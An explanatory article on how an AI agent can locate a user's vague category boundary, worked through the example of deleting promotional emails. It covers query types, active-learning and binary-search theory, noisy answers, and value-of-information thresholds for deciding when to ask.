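# Asking users where a category begins and ends: how AI systems can locate a person's concept boundary before acting

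## What it means to ask where a category ends

A user tells an AI agent to delete the promotional emails from an inbox of 1,000 messages. Most of the messages are easy to classify. The agent should delete a clothes shop's sale announcement and keep a letter from the user's sister. But the instruction doesn't make clear whether to delete order receipts, a charity's newsletter or a discount offer from the user's dentist. The agent can guess, or it can ask the user a few questions first. Choosing those questions well is an old problem in machine learning and decision analysis. It arises with any request that names a category, such as "unsafe" images or "rude" comments.

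The category line separates the messages this user would call "promotional" from the ones they wouldn't. A hypothesis is one candidate version of the user's category, which assigns every message to in or out. Suppose the agent is unsure only about the three kinds of message above, and each kind is either entirely in or entirely out. Then there are eight hypotheses (2 × 2 × 2), from "delete all three kinds" to "keep all three". Each answer from the user rules out the hypotheses that conflict with it. Learning theorists call the remaining hypotheses the version space. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) explains how the version space identifies the cases worth asking about. If two remaining hypotheses classify a message differently, that message is in the learner's region of uncertainty.

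A borderline case is something else. It is a message close to the category line, on which the user may hesitate, change their mind or differ from other users. The agent's doubt and the user's doubt need not coincide. Receipts may be wide open for the agent although the user has never for a moment thought of them as promotional, and there one question does a lot of good. The charity's newsletter may be hard for both of them, and then a quick "yes, delete it" is weaker evidence than it looks. (All of this assumes that the user has a line to find, which is itself open to some doubt.)

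### Why the word leaves the line open

Any English speaker understands "Delete the promotional emails", but "promotional" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 180 cm in height, for whom the question "is he tall?" has no absolute answer. The answer also depends on who is judging. A 16-year-old and a 50-year-old apply "old" to different people, and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people's own height partly influences whom they call tall. So an agent could not learn where this user draws the line from a better dictionary or a poll of other users. Mail services already sort email by their own criteria, but some users want finer folders than the default "Spam" and "Promotions",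 as Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) note in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*.

Lawyers had this argument long before software developers did. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. Lon Fuller's reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), argued for looking to a rule's purpose rather than the meaning of its individual words. It asked whether the park rule forbids mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. It also imagined two men arrested under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One is a passenger who nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The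 other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. The word "sleep" applies only to the passenger, even though the law was evidently meant to stop people like the other man instead.

Hart's picture is good enough for most of the 1,000 messages in the inbox, and it suggests that the agent should ask about the ones in the penumbra. Fuller's examples show why it may fail for the rest. Where the category ends depends on the purpose behind the request, which the request does not state. A user who wants to free up storage may be glad to lose the charity's newsletter with its large photographs, while one who wants to stop spending money may care a good deal about removing the shops' messages and not at all about removing the charity's. Even the sale announcement, which is as clear a case as there is, might contain a voucher that the user meant to redeem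 on Saturday.

### A missing detail and an unclear category

Some incomplete requests don't have this problem. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather without naming a place, the agent can ask which city, and the answer "Leeds" leaves nothing to infer. But if the agent asks whether a particular shoe-shop receipt is promotional and the user says no, that "no" might cover receipts from that shop, all receipts, or everything that records a payment, including the charity's thank-you for a donation. The user has classified one message, and the agent must apply that answer to others the user has not seen.

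Formally, a missing detail is a value, while a category is a function. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a function *f* that maps inputs to outputs and differs from user to user. Here, the inputs are messages and the outputs are "delete" and "keep". Two users who type the same instruction may therefore have set different tasks.

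The distinction also matters for testing. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) is a benchmark for whether language models seek information from users in open conversation. Under its rewriting instructions, one variant of each query blurs the user's intent but keeps every detail, and another cuts the query to a topic phrase of five to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). Each detail is a named field with a value, some trigger words and a short ready-made answer. This format works very well for missing details, since one good question can retrieve the value, but less well for category boundaries, because no single stored answer contains the boundary. The variant with blurred intent still shows that a request can include every detail and leave the user's aim unclear.

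### The kinds of question

The simplest question shows the user one case and asks whether it belongs to the category, such as "Is this receipt from the shoe shop promotional?" This is a label question, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls a membership query. The agent can take the message from the inbox or invent one. Invented cases have a poor record with human answerers. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had people label handwritten characters that a learner had generated, and many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol. This is much less of a problem now that language models can write readable emails. An invented receipt with no advertising might even isolate the question better than any real one.

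A comparison asks the user a question about two cases, such as "Which is more promotional, the charity's newsletter or the dentist's discount?" *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of films, where a label question asks whether a person liked a film and a comparison asks which of two films they preferred. Comparisons let the agent skip questions. If the user finds the dentist's discount more promotional and then decides to keep it, the newsletter stays too. This works only where the cases have a natural order, as Kane and colleagues acknowledge, and a user may find that a receipt and a newsletter have none.

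Rule questions concern a general feature, such as "Do order receipts ever count as promotional?" Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, call them region queries, because one answer covers a whole region of cases. In Angluin's scheme, the receipts question is a disjointness query. The answerer says whether two sets, here receipts and promotional messages, have no member in common, and gives an example if they overlap ("only the ones that are half advertisement"). Angluin saw a practical reason for such questions: it may be hard for a system learning to recognise tumours to fabricate an X-ray with exactly the features in question, and an expert could more easily answer in general terms. Settles reports user studies by Raghavan and colleagues in which people often found it much easier to label single words than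 whole documents, which is some evidence that general questions can be easy for people too. But users may overlook exceptions, for example by answering "never" because they forgot the receipts with coupons at the bottom.

An open question, such as "What makes you want to keep an email from a company?", leaves the form of the answer to the user. According to Li and colleagues, such questions can draw out the broadest and most abstract information, but they may be too broad or too hard to answer. They are also the natural way to learn the purpose that Fuller cared about.

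Angluin also studied the equivalence query, which asks whether a whole hypothesis is correct. In the inbox example, the assistant would show a preview and ask, "Here are the 400 messages I would delete. Is the list right?" The user either approves the list or points to a mistake. Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer such a query reliably, and few users will read 400 subject lines with care. Her substitute is to draw cases at random and check the hypothesis against each, so the user answers a handful of label questions instead of reviewing the whole list.

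If the agent could ask any question, it could in principle halve the number of hypotheses each time. With the eight hypotheses above, it could ask "Is the number of these three kinds that you consider promotional odd?", and either answer would eliminate exactly four, but nobody wants to answer a question like that. Kane and colleagues note more generally that questions have to suit the person who answers them, and they cite experiments in which learners with too rich a set of questions did poorly in practice.

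Answers vary too, and Herde and colleagues distinguish plain verdicts, graded verdicts ("probably keep") and explanations. A user who responds to a label question about one receipt with "No, because I paid for it" also provides most of the information a rule question would elicit.

### Four ways to tell a system what to do

Answering questions is only one way for a user to specify a category. Li and colleagues classify the methods along two axes. The first is whether a method is passive, taking the user's specification all at once, or interactive, choosing each request for information based on earlier answers. The second is whether the user supplies labelled examples or free text.

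| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Supervised labelling: the user marks a batch of emails "delete" or "keep", and a model learns from the batch | Active learning: the system picks the email whose label would be most informative, the user labels it, and the system picks again |
| **Free text** | Prompting: the user writes a paragraph on what "promotional" means | Free-form questioning: a language model asks questions in ordinary language and the user replies in their own words |

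The passive methods leave the user to foresee the hard cases. Li and colleagues give the example of a reader who likes articles on tennis. The reader could be interested in the professional circuit or in advice on improving their serve, and a few sample articles may never reveal whether they also want satire about tennis. Similarly, a user who writes a paragraph about promotional email will probably mention shops but may not think of email from their dentist.

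In active learning, the system finds the hard cases, but the user can only label them. Li and colleagues developed generative active task elicitation to add free-form questioning, which earlier methods lacked. The language model may ask the user to label an edge case it has written, ask a yes-or-no question such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?", or ask an open question. The user can reply to any of these at whatever length they like.

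Which cell suits a user seems to depend on what they already know about their preference. Wang and colleagues had 37 non-programmers build personal filters for YouTube comments by labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model, with up to 15 minutes for each method. Prompting generally produced a better filter sooner, mainly because it caught more of the comments that participants wanted removed. But participants found labelling easiest when their preference was ill-defined but intuitive, rules easiest for specific topics or events, and prompts easiest when the preference was fairly clear and general. The receipts and the newsletter look like ill-defined preferences, because people recognise a case more readily than they can describe the class. When their prompts stopped improving, participants borrowed from the other methods by pasting in misclassified comments as examples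 or writing prompts that read like rules.

### What a good set of questions achieves

An agent that asked about all 1,000 messages would make no mistakes, at least if the user answered carefully, and would be useless. Li and colleagues therefore set two quantities against each other: how far the system's decisions depart from the user's, and how much effort the user spends. In a slightly simplified notation, the aim is to find the way of asking that minimises

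$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,A(f,\hat f_s)+\lambda\,C(s)\,\big]$$

Here *f* is the user's own sorting of the messages, *s* is everything the user has told the agent, and *f̂ₛ* is the sorting the agent infers from *s*. *A* measures how much the two sortings disagree; for in-or-out decisions, it can be the share of messages on which they differ. *C* is the user's effort, in minutes or words typed, and λ sets the trade-off between effort and mistakes. The expectation 𝔼 averages over users and the conversations the agent might have with them.

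Suppose the user would keep all 40 order receipts in the inbox, but the agent deletes them and gets everything else right. Then *A* is 40/1,000, or 0.04. One rule question about receipts would reduce *A* to zero, so the question is worth asking if its λ*C* is below 0.04.

Counting disagreements is too crude for deletion, though. Leaving 40 flyers in the inbox also scores 0.04, and the user can clear those in a minute, while a permanently deleted receipt may be the only proof of purchase. Herde and colleagues write the objective as misclassification cost plus annotation cost. They let the misclassification cost depend on the direction of the mistake or on the individual case, and they also allow a cap on total effort. Li and colleagues in effect used a cap in their experiments by giving every method the same five minutes with the user. That avoids choosing a value for λ, which nobody knows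 very precisely.

This objective also lets the agent skip some questions. Boutilier (2002) points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that a system can usually reach the best decision without full knowledge of what the user wants. If the inbox contains no political fundraising emails, the agent doesn't need to know today whether this user would count them as promotional. The distinction could matter if the user gave a standing instruction to delete promotional mail as it arrives, because the relevant cases would then include messages nobody has sent yet.

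### Origins

The ideas come from three fields that long developed more or less separately. Angluin's 1988 paper gave the theory of learning by queries its formal framework. Active learning, in which the system chooses which cases to have labelled, took practical form in the 1990s; Settles credits Cohn, Atlas and Ladner with selective sampling and Lewis and Gale with drawing questions from a pool of real cases, both in 1994. Decision analysts started from a choice that someone has to make. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) described a procedure that asks about a person's preferences until the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a set threshold, and Boutilier built on it by planning the questions as a sequence. Language models then made free-form questions practical. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation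 With Large Language Models* (2025) lists several methods descended from or related to that of Li and colleagues, including STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to ask better clarifying questions.

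## Theory: how many answers it takes to locate a line

Suppose the agent can sort the 1,000 emails from least to most promotional, and the user would delete everything beyond some point in that order. The category line is a single cut-off. It may lie before the first email, after the last, or in any of the 999 gaps between neighbours, so there are 1,001 hypotheses. The agent asks about email 500. If the user calls it promotional, so is everything after it, and the cut-off must lie in one of the 500 places before it. If the user wants to keep it, 501 places remain. The agent then keeps asking about the middle email of the remaining stretch, and the number of hypotheses falls from 1,001 to at most 501, 251, 126, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Ten label questions are therefore enough to sort the whole inbox. This method is binary search, and the number of questions it needs grows very slowly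 with the size of the inbox. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, points out that about 20 chosen labels can achieve what would otherwise take a million.

Asking about emails at random is far slower than binary search. With *n* random labels, the error in locating the cut-off shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. With *n* labels chosen by binary search, it is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as Castro, Kalish and colleagues explain in *Human Active Learning*. In the inbox, ten random labels leave on average about 167 emails between the last labelled email the user kept and the first one they deleted. An agent asking at random would need about 667 questions on average to cover both emails next to the cut-off.

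Both figures depend on the emails being in the right order. The agent has to produce that order, perhaps by having a language model score each email, and the user may rank the messages differently. Suppose the user would delete the charity's newsletter and keep the dentist's discount, but the agent has ranked the discount as more promotional. Then no cut-off in the agent's list matches what the user wants, and the agent will settle on a wrong one even if the user answers ten questions correctly.

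### Halving any set of hypotheses

The arithmetic of the best case applies to categories of any shape. The answers to *k* yes-or-no questions can form 2ᵏ patterns, and each pattern can identify at most one hypothesis. So *N* hypotheses need at least log₂ *N* questions in the worst case. Nine questions are not enough for the sorted inbox, because 2⁹ is only 512. The eight hypotheses about receipts, the newsletter and the dentist need three questions, and one about each kind of message is enough.

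This suggests a general strategy of asking whichever question splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, weighting them by how likely they are. *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* lists fault testing and disease diagnosis among the strategy's uses. Many people had described it as optimal before Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, worked out how much worse than the best strategy it can be. If all *N* hypotheses are equally likely, it needs on average at most 4 ln *N* times as many label questions as the best strategy. This guarantee is rather weak, since for 1,001 hypotheses the factor is about 28, which would allow 280 questions where ten are enough. In the sorted inbox, however, the strategy is the same as binary search and takes ten questions.

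Halving can choose poor questions because it looks only one question ahead. If the hypotheses form several tight clusters, and a binary search would work quickly inside each one, the best opening questions identify the user's cluster, even if they eliminate few hypotheses at first. Halving passes over these questions because it selects for immediate eliminations. Very unequal probabilities make this problem worse. Dasgupta constructed a case with 2*n* + 1 hypotheses in which the best strategy averages fewer than three questions and halving averages at least *n*/2.

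Knowing something about the user in advance reduces the number of questions, but only modestly. Suppose the agent has seen what this user deleted last year. It assigns a 90% probability to the cut-off being in one of 16 neighbouring positions and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 985. The entropy of this distribution, which measures uncertainty in bits, is about 5.1, compared with almost 10 when all positions are equally likely. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes a strategy, based on a classic code for compressing messages, that needs on average about two comparisons more than the entropy. Asking for the label of one email in a sorted list is such a comparison, because the answer shows whether the cut-off lies before or after that email. The agent therefore needs about seven questions instead of ten. If the user's habits have changed since last year, it will need more than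 ten.

### Categories that resist halving

The bound of log₂ *N* is only a minimum. An agent gets near it when an available question splits the hypotheses evenly, but many categories have no such question.

In the extreme case, the user's choices follow no pattern that the agent can use to predict the answer about one email from answers about the others. Any subset of the 1,000 emails might be the right one, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses and the agent must ask 1,000 questions.

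A category with a single unknown member can take far more questions to locate. Suppose the user wants to delete exactly one of 1,000 emails and the agent has no idea which. There are 1,000 hypotheses, about as many as for the sorted inbox, so the lower bound is again ten questions. But a "no" about one email eliminates only that email. Angluin proved that the worst case takes *N* − 1 questions, or 999 here, by imagining an adversary who answers "no" for as long as two candidates remain. On average the agent will need about 500. A question about a group, such as "Is it one of these 500?", halves the candidates, so ten such questions find the email. The difficulty comes from asking about one email at a time, which is a good reason to ask rule questions when the category is rare.

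An agent that asks for labels still needs many of them even if it knows how many emails belong to the category. Dasgupta considered categories that contain exactly *d* of *m* cases, with no restriction on which ones, and showed that every strategy needs at least *m*/8 labels on average when *d* is at least two and *m* is at least 2*d*. For the inbox, that means an average of at least 125 questions, even if the user has said that exactly two messages belong to the category.

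Some categories fall between these extremes because they have a pattern that is hard to find. Suppose the agent sorts the inbox from automatic messages (security codes, receipts) to personal ones (the sister's letter). Promotional mail might then occupy a band in the middle, with a cut-off at each end. Dasgupta analysed such intervals in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. Until the agent has found one email inside the band, each "no" provides very little information. Once it has found one, it can locate the ends with two binary searches. If the band holds 400 emails, the agent will need two or three random questions on average to find one of them, and at most about 20 more to locate both ends. If the band holds 20 emails, it will need nearly 50 questions on average just to find the first. The agent can't know at the outset how many questions it will need, because that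 depends on the size of the band it is trying to find.

The agent can easily find a member of "promotional" by guessing an obvious one, such as the clothes shop's sale, or by asking the user to point to one. Finding a member is harder when the category's members are rare and unlike one another. For example, a person who wants "unsafe" images flagged may never have seen the worst one in the collection.

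Adding a second feature can spoil a binary search too. If each email has two scores, one for how commercial it is and one for how useful, and the user weighs one against the other, the category boundary is a straight line on a chart of those scores. If the emails lie on a circle in that chart, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. The hypotheses then include "delete only this one" for every email, and the worst case is again 1,000 questions. Dasgupta showed that this worst case is unusual. If every straight-line division of the circle is equally likely, the average number of questions is still only proportional to log *m*, though lopsided categories take many more.

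So far the agent has kept track of every hypothesis, but many practical systems keep only their current best guess and ask about the case closest to its line. This can leave the line permanently in the wrong place. Dasgupta's survey gives an example with cases in four groups along a scale, the outer two holding 45% each and the inner two 5% each. A few random labels will probably all come from the large groups. The system then draws its first line near the middle and asks only about cases near that line, so it never reaches one of the small groups, which it confidently mislabels. It settles on a cut-off with 5% errors although another would give 2.5%, which in the inbox means 50 mistakes instead of 25. The remedy, which goes back to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, is to ask about any case on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. In many settings this needs exponentially fewer labels than choosing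 cases at random.

The remaining possibility is that the user's category is not among the hypotheses, as with the badly sorted list. Suppose the best available hypothesis has an error rate of ν, and the agent tries to come within ε of that rate. Dasgupta's survey reports that there are always situations in which the number of labels must grow in proportion to (ν/ε)². If the best cut-off in the agent's ordering misclassifies 50 emails, the agent needs on the order of 100 labels to come within five emails of that result. To come within one, it needs on the order of 2,500, which is more than the inbox holds. An agent in this position would do better to ask the user what it has misunderstood about the ordering.

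### Approving a list, and teaching by example

In theory, Angluin's equivalence query, the preview of the whole list, is much more powerful than a label question. The agent can build the list from the emails that more than half of the remaining hypotheses include. When the user points out a mistake, at least half of those hypotheses share it, and the agent can rule them all out. So about log₂ *N* lists suffice for any set of *N* hypotheses.

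The method even solves the case of the single unknown member in one step. No email is in more than half of the hypotheses, so the agent proposes to delete nothing, and the user replies, "You've missed this one." The agent has saved 999 questions because the user has searched the inbox for it. This is a general problem with equivalence queries, where the agent asks few questions because the user does so much work to answer each one.

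Angluin's substitute checks the hypothesis against cases drawn at random, so it can't give certainty. If the agent sorts a fraction ε of the emails wrongly, the chance that *q* random checks find no mistakes is (1 − ε)^*q*. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of emails are wrong, the user would need about 300 checks without an error; for fewer than 5%, 59 are enough. Ten checks without an error, about as many as most people would put up with, rule out only error rates above 26% at the same confidence. A short spot check can therefore catch a badly mistaken agent, but many more checks are needed to confirm that an agent's error rate is low.

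The user could instead choose the examples. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a set of hypotheses as the number of labelled examples that a helpful teacher must show, in the worst case, so that only the right hypothesis fits. For the sorted inbox it is two: the last email to keep and the first to delete. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways to locate a single cut-off. The error is about 1/*n* after *n* random labels and about 1/2ⁿ after *n* questions chosen by the learner, while a teacher needs two examples.

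The teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of label questions, because any series of answers that identifies the category would also work as a set of teaching examples. This bound can be very high. For example, a user may want to delete all 1,000 emails while the agent suspects there may be one exception. Each "yes, delete that too" rules out only one possible exception, so even the most helpful teacher must go through all 1,000. Goldman and Kearns proved that in cases this bad, a single hypothesis causes the difficulty, which here is "delete everything". If the user rules it out at the start by saying that there is exactly one email to keep, the number of examples needed falls from 1,000 to one.

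Teaching is demanding for the user, who has to know where their line is and which hypotheses the agent is considering. Someone who could pick out the last email to keep and the first to delete would have little need for an agent that asks questions. The result is more useful as a reason to let users volunteer examples and remarks alongside their answers.

### When some answers are wrong

Binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer. With 10% answer noise, one answer in ten differs from the judgement the user would give on reflection, and the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An early mistake does the most harm. If the cut-off lies at email 700 and the user mistakenly calls email 500 promotional, the agent asks only about earlier emails, settles on a cut-off near 500, and deletes about 200 emails that the user wanted to keep.

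Probabilistic bisection fixes this by shifting belief between hypotheses instead of discarding them, as binary search does. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) recounts that Horstein devised it for a sender who transmits a number over an unreliable channel and can see which digits arrived wrong. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, by Castro and Nowak, applies it to category lines. The agent starts with equal belief in every position of the cut-off. It asks about the email at the median, where the cut-off is equally likely to lie on either side, then updates its belief by Bayes' rule and asks about the new median.

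If the user makes the same mistake at email 500, the agent puts 90% of its belief before that email and 10% after it, which makes the new median email 278. The user correctly answers that they want to keep email 278, and the median moves to 401. Two more correct answers move it to 470 and then to 571, back past email 500. However, progress is slower than with binary search when the answers are right. If the first answer had been correct, binary search would have gone straight to email 250 without harm.

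Burnashev and Zigangirov made the method easier to analyse by allowing questions only at positions on a fixed grid, which a list of emails already provides. They also treated each answer as slightly less reliable than it was when updating the estimate. With these changes, the error provably falls exponentially with the number of questions, as it does without noise, but the guarantee is loose. Castro and colleagues quote a bound that shrinks by about 11% per question at 10% noise, so guaranteeing an average error below one email in 1,000 takes 69 questions.

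Information theory shows how much better any method could do. The user's cut-off is in effect a message, and each answer transmits part of it over a noisy channel. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the resulting limit, which methods can approach when the list is long:

$$\text{questions}\approx\frac{\log_2 N}{1-H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the answer noise, and 1 − *H*(*p*) is the number of bits an answer carries. A perfectly reliable answer carries one bit. At 10% noise it carries about 0.53, so getting the ten bits needed for the sorted inbox takes about 19 questions. As noise increases, the number of questions needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply.

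| Answer noise | Bits per answer | Questions for 1,001 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 343 |

Requiring high confidence raises these figures. By the lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), an agent needs about 24 questions to be 99% sure of the cut-off at 10% noise, though the formula is exact only for very long lists. About five of those questions are repeated checks of the two emails on either side of the cut-off.

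An agent must also decide how far to trust its user's answers, and too much trust does more damage than too little. *Detecting Statements in Text* (2024) used probabilistic bisection with human annotators to set the score above which a text counts as making a particular claim. When the method treated answers as 60% or 70% reliable, its estimate came closest to the best threshold after about 30 annotations and then levelled off. At 80%, the estimate also got close, but the method then ran out of suitable texts. At 90%, the estimate began to drift erratically away from the best threshold at the eighth annotation. Thirty annotations for a single threshold is many more than binary search would suggest.

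### The hardest questions are the ones the method prefers

All of these calculations use the same noise level for every email, but a user's answers are almost certainly noisier for some emails than for others. A user who never wavers over the sale announcement may hesitate over the charity's newsletter, and in every method that narrows down the category line, most of the questions are about borderline cases like the newsletter.

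In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak show that how fast the error falls depends on how the chance of the answer "promotional" changes along the sorted list. If it jumps at the line, say from 10% to 90%, the error falls exponentially, as before. If it climbs steadily through 50%, the answers nearest the line are little better than coin flips. With *n* answers, the error then falls only as 1/*n* for well-chosen questions, against *n*^(−2/3) for random ones. Ignoring constant factors, 100 chosen questions are then worth about 1,000 random ones. If the chance is nearly flat around the line, choosing the questions hardly helps. Castro and Nowak describe labels near such a boundary as "almost devoid of information", and they consider the steady climb the most likely case in practice.

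These analyses weight each mistake by how clearly the user leans one way, so misplacing the line among emails that the user would decide by a coin flip adds almost no error. To reduce the risk of deleting a wanted message, an agent can look for the point where the user would say "promotional" nine times in ten, rather than the 50% point, and delete only the emails beyond it. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the information limit to targets other than 50%.

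An obvious way to handle unreliable answers is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) finds that this works when errors are independent each time, but increases the number of questions by a logarithmic factor. In the sorted inbox with 10% noise, asking each of the ten questions seven times gives about a 97% chance of getting all ten right. That takes 70 questions, roughly three times the information limit.

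With a real user, even this may fail. If the user calls a receipt promotional because they have misread the sender's name, or because they misunderstand what the agent means by "promotional", they will probably say the same thing the second time. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, call such errors persistent. Seven identical answers then carry no more information than one, and the agent's confidence rises for no reason. The agent has to ask related questions instead, for example about a receipt from another shop, and look for answers that don't fit together. Angluin and colleagues also studied users who may say "I don't know". They suggest a sensible way to treat that reply: if the user can't classify a case, the agent may classify it either way and still count as correct. (For an agent that deletes things, "keep" is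 the safer of the two.)

Baum and Lang's handwriting experiment also failed because people's answers were unreliable. By Angluin and colleagues' account, a typical question showed "a random-looking blur midway between" a 5 and a 7, and people answered very inconsistently. The proof for Baum's algorithm, which trains a neural network by asking for labels, assumed correct answers, but nobody could read the images whose labels would have been most informative.

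Drawing the questions from a pool of real cases, as Dasgupta prefers, would have solved only half of the problem, because the images also lay on the boundary between two categories, where people tend to be inconsistent about natural cases too. Even if the agent asks only about emails from the user's own inbox, the most informative email may be the one the user can't decide about.

### What "exact" can mean

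Under Angluin's strictest criterion, exact identification, the agent gets one guess, which must agree with the user on every possible email, including those not yet written. No number of label questions about a fixed inbox can achieve this, because a new email may always fall between the last one kept and the first one deleted.

A looser criterion, due to Valiant, asks that the agent be probably approximately correct. This means that, with high probability, its error rate on cases drawn from some source must be below a chosen limit. How many questions this saves depends on the shape of the category. In the sorted inbox it saves few. Six questions leave at most 16 possible cut-offs, and an agent that picks the middle one will misclassify at most eight emails, so the last four questions only prevent those errors. For a category with one unknown member, the criterion saves every question but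 isn't much help, because an agent that asks nothing and deletes nothing is 99.9% accurate yet misses the only email the user wanted deleted.

Allowing some mistakes doesn't always make a hard case easier, either. Suppose the inbox holds 20 emails from each of 50 senders, and the user wants to delete either everything from one sender or nothing. An agent allowed nine mistakes still has to ask about all 50 senders before it can safely delete nothing. More generally, Dasgupta notes that in bad cases an agent allowed *k* mistakes among *m* items still needs a number of questions proportional to *m*/*k*.

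For a one-off request, it is sensible to judge the agent only on how it sorts the user's 1,000 existing emails. Dasgupta bases his analysis on this idea, counting only the different ways the hypotheses can divide the actual pool, which is how infinitely many possible cut-offs became 1,001. Two cut-offs in the same gap delete the same emails, so the agent doesn't need to know which is the "true" one. The difference matters if the user adds, "and keep doing this from now on." If new mail resembles the old, about one message in 500 will land in the gap that the ten questions left open.

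## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

Ten label questions are enough to locate the cut-off in the sorted inbox, but asking all ten makes sense only if every remaining doubt is worth resolving. To decide whether to ask, the agent has to measure the harm from mistakes and the burden of questions in the same unit.

Suppose deleting an email the user wanted has a loss of 20, keeping a promotional email has a loss of 1, and each question has a loss of 0.3. (These figures are invented, and a real agent would need to measure how much its questions bother people.) Let *p* be the agent's probability that an email is promotional. The expected loss is *p* for keeping the email and 20(1 − *p*) for deleting it. The two are equal at *p* = 20/21, or about 0.952, so an agent that can't ask should keep every email that is less than about 95% likely to be promotional.

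If the agent asks and gets a reliable answer, it will make no mistake on that email. Asking therefore saves the expected cost of acting without an answer, which is the smaller of *p* and 20(1 − *p*). That saving exceeds the 0.3 cost of asking only when *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.985. Below 0.3, keeping the email will probably do no harm, and only a little if it does. Above 0.985, deleting the email is so unlikely to be a mistake that its expected cost is lower than the cost of interrupting the user.

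### Information gain and value of information

An agent can rank its possible questions by how much it will learn from them or by how much they will improve what it does. Let *b* be the agent's current belief, meaning the probability it gives to each hypothesis, and let *b*ᵧ be its belief after answer *y* to question *q*. Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy *H*:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(b)-\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,H(b_y)$$

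Value of information is the average fall in the expected cost of the best available action *a*, such as "delete" or "keep":

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\min_a \mathbb{E}_b[\text{cost}(a)]-\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,\min_a \mathbb{E}_{b_y}[\text{cost}(a)]$$

The agent should consider asking *q* if its value of information is greater than the question cost *c*.

The two measures often rank questions differently. Suppose one email is 50% likely to be promotional and another is 95% likely. A reliable answer gives one bit of information about the first email and only 0.29 bits about the second, so an agent that maximises information gain will ask about the first. But asking about the first saves 0.5, while asking about the second saves 0.95. The second question saves more because 95% is still below the agent's threshold for deletion, so the agent keeps the email unless it asks, and the answer would nearly always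 allow it to delete the email.

The value of a question also depends on how many emails the answer affects. Suppose the agent is evenly divided over 40 order receipts, which it expects the user to treat alike, and over a single discount offer from the dentist. Either answer would give the agent one bit of information, but the answer about the receipts would prevent 20 mistakes on average and the answer about the dentist 0.5. A question about a kind of email that isn't in the inbox may also provide one bit, but it would prevent no mistakes. An answer that provides no information can't prevent mistakes either, because it leaves the agent's belief unchanged and so can't improve its action.

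When both kinds of mistake are equally bad and each question concerns one email, the two measures rank the questions in the same order, starting with emails that are 50% likely to be promotional. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, gives a rule for this case. If any mistake carries a penalty of 1, asking beats guessing when the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is below the chance that the best guess is wrong. With a penalty of 0.3 for asking and a 10% chance of a wrong answer, the agent would ask only about emails between 40% and 60% likely to be promotional. Most treatments of uncertainty assume something like this symmetry between mistakes, which fits deletion badly.

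Value of information is the older idea in decision analysis. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace it to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Some current work, such as the training method in *InfoPO*, falls between the two measures. This method rewards an agent for an exchange with the user if the reply measurably changes what the agent is likely to do next. This filters out answers that don't affect the agent's behaviour, but a reply that moves the agent from one harmless action to another could earn as much reward as one that prevents the loss of a receipt.

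### Act, ask or leave alone

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this reasoning to LookOut, an email assistant. When a user opened a message in Microsoft Outlook, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz gave a utility to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. Each option's expected utility, plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, is a straight line, and the best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment window, but a user who wants the appointment would rather have it without being asked. Asking is therefore best in the middle of the range, between two thresholds.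 The inbox example also has two thresholds, 0.3 and 0.985, which the agent can use instead of recalculating expected costs for each message.

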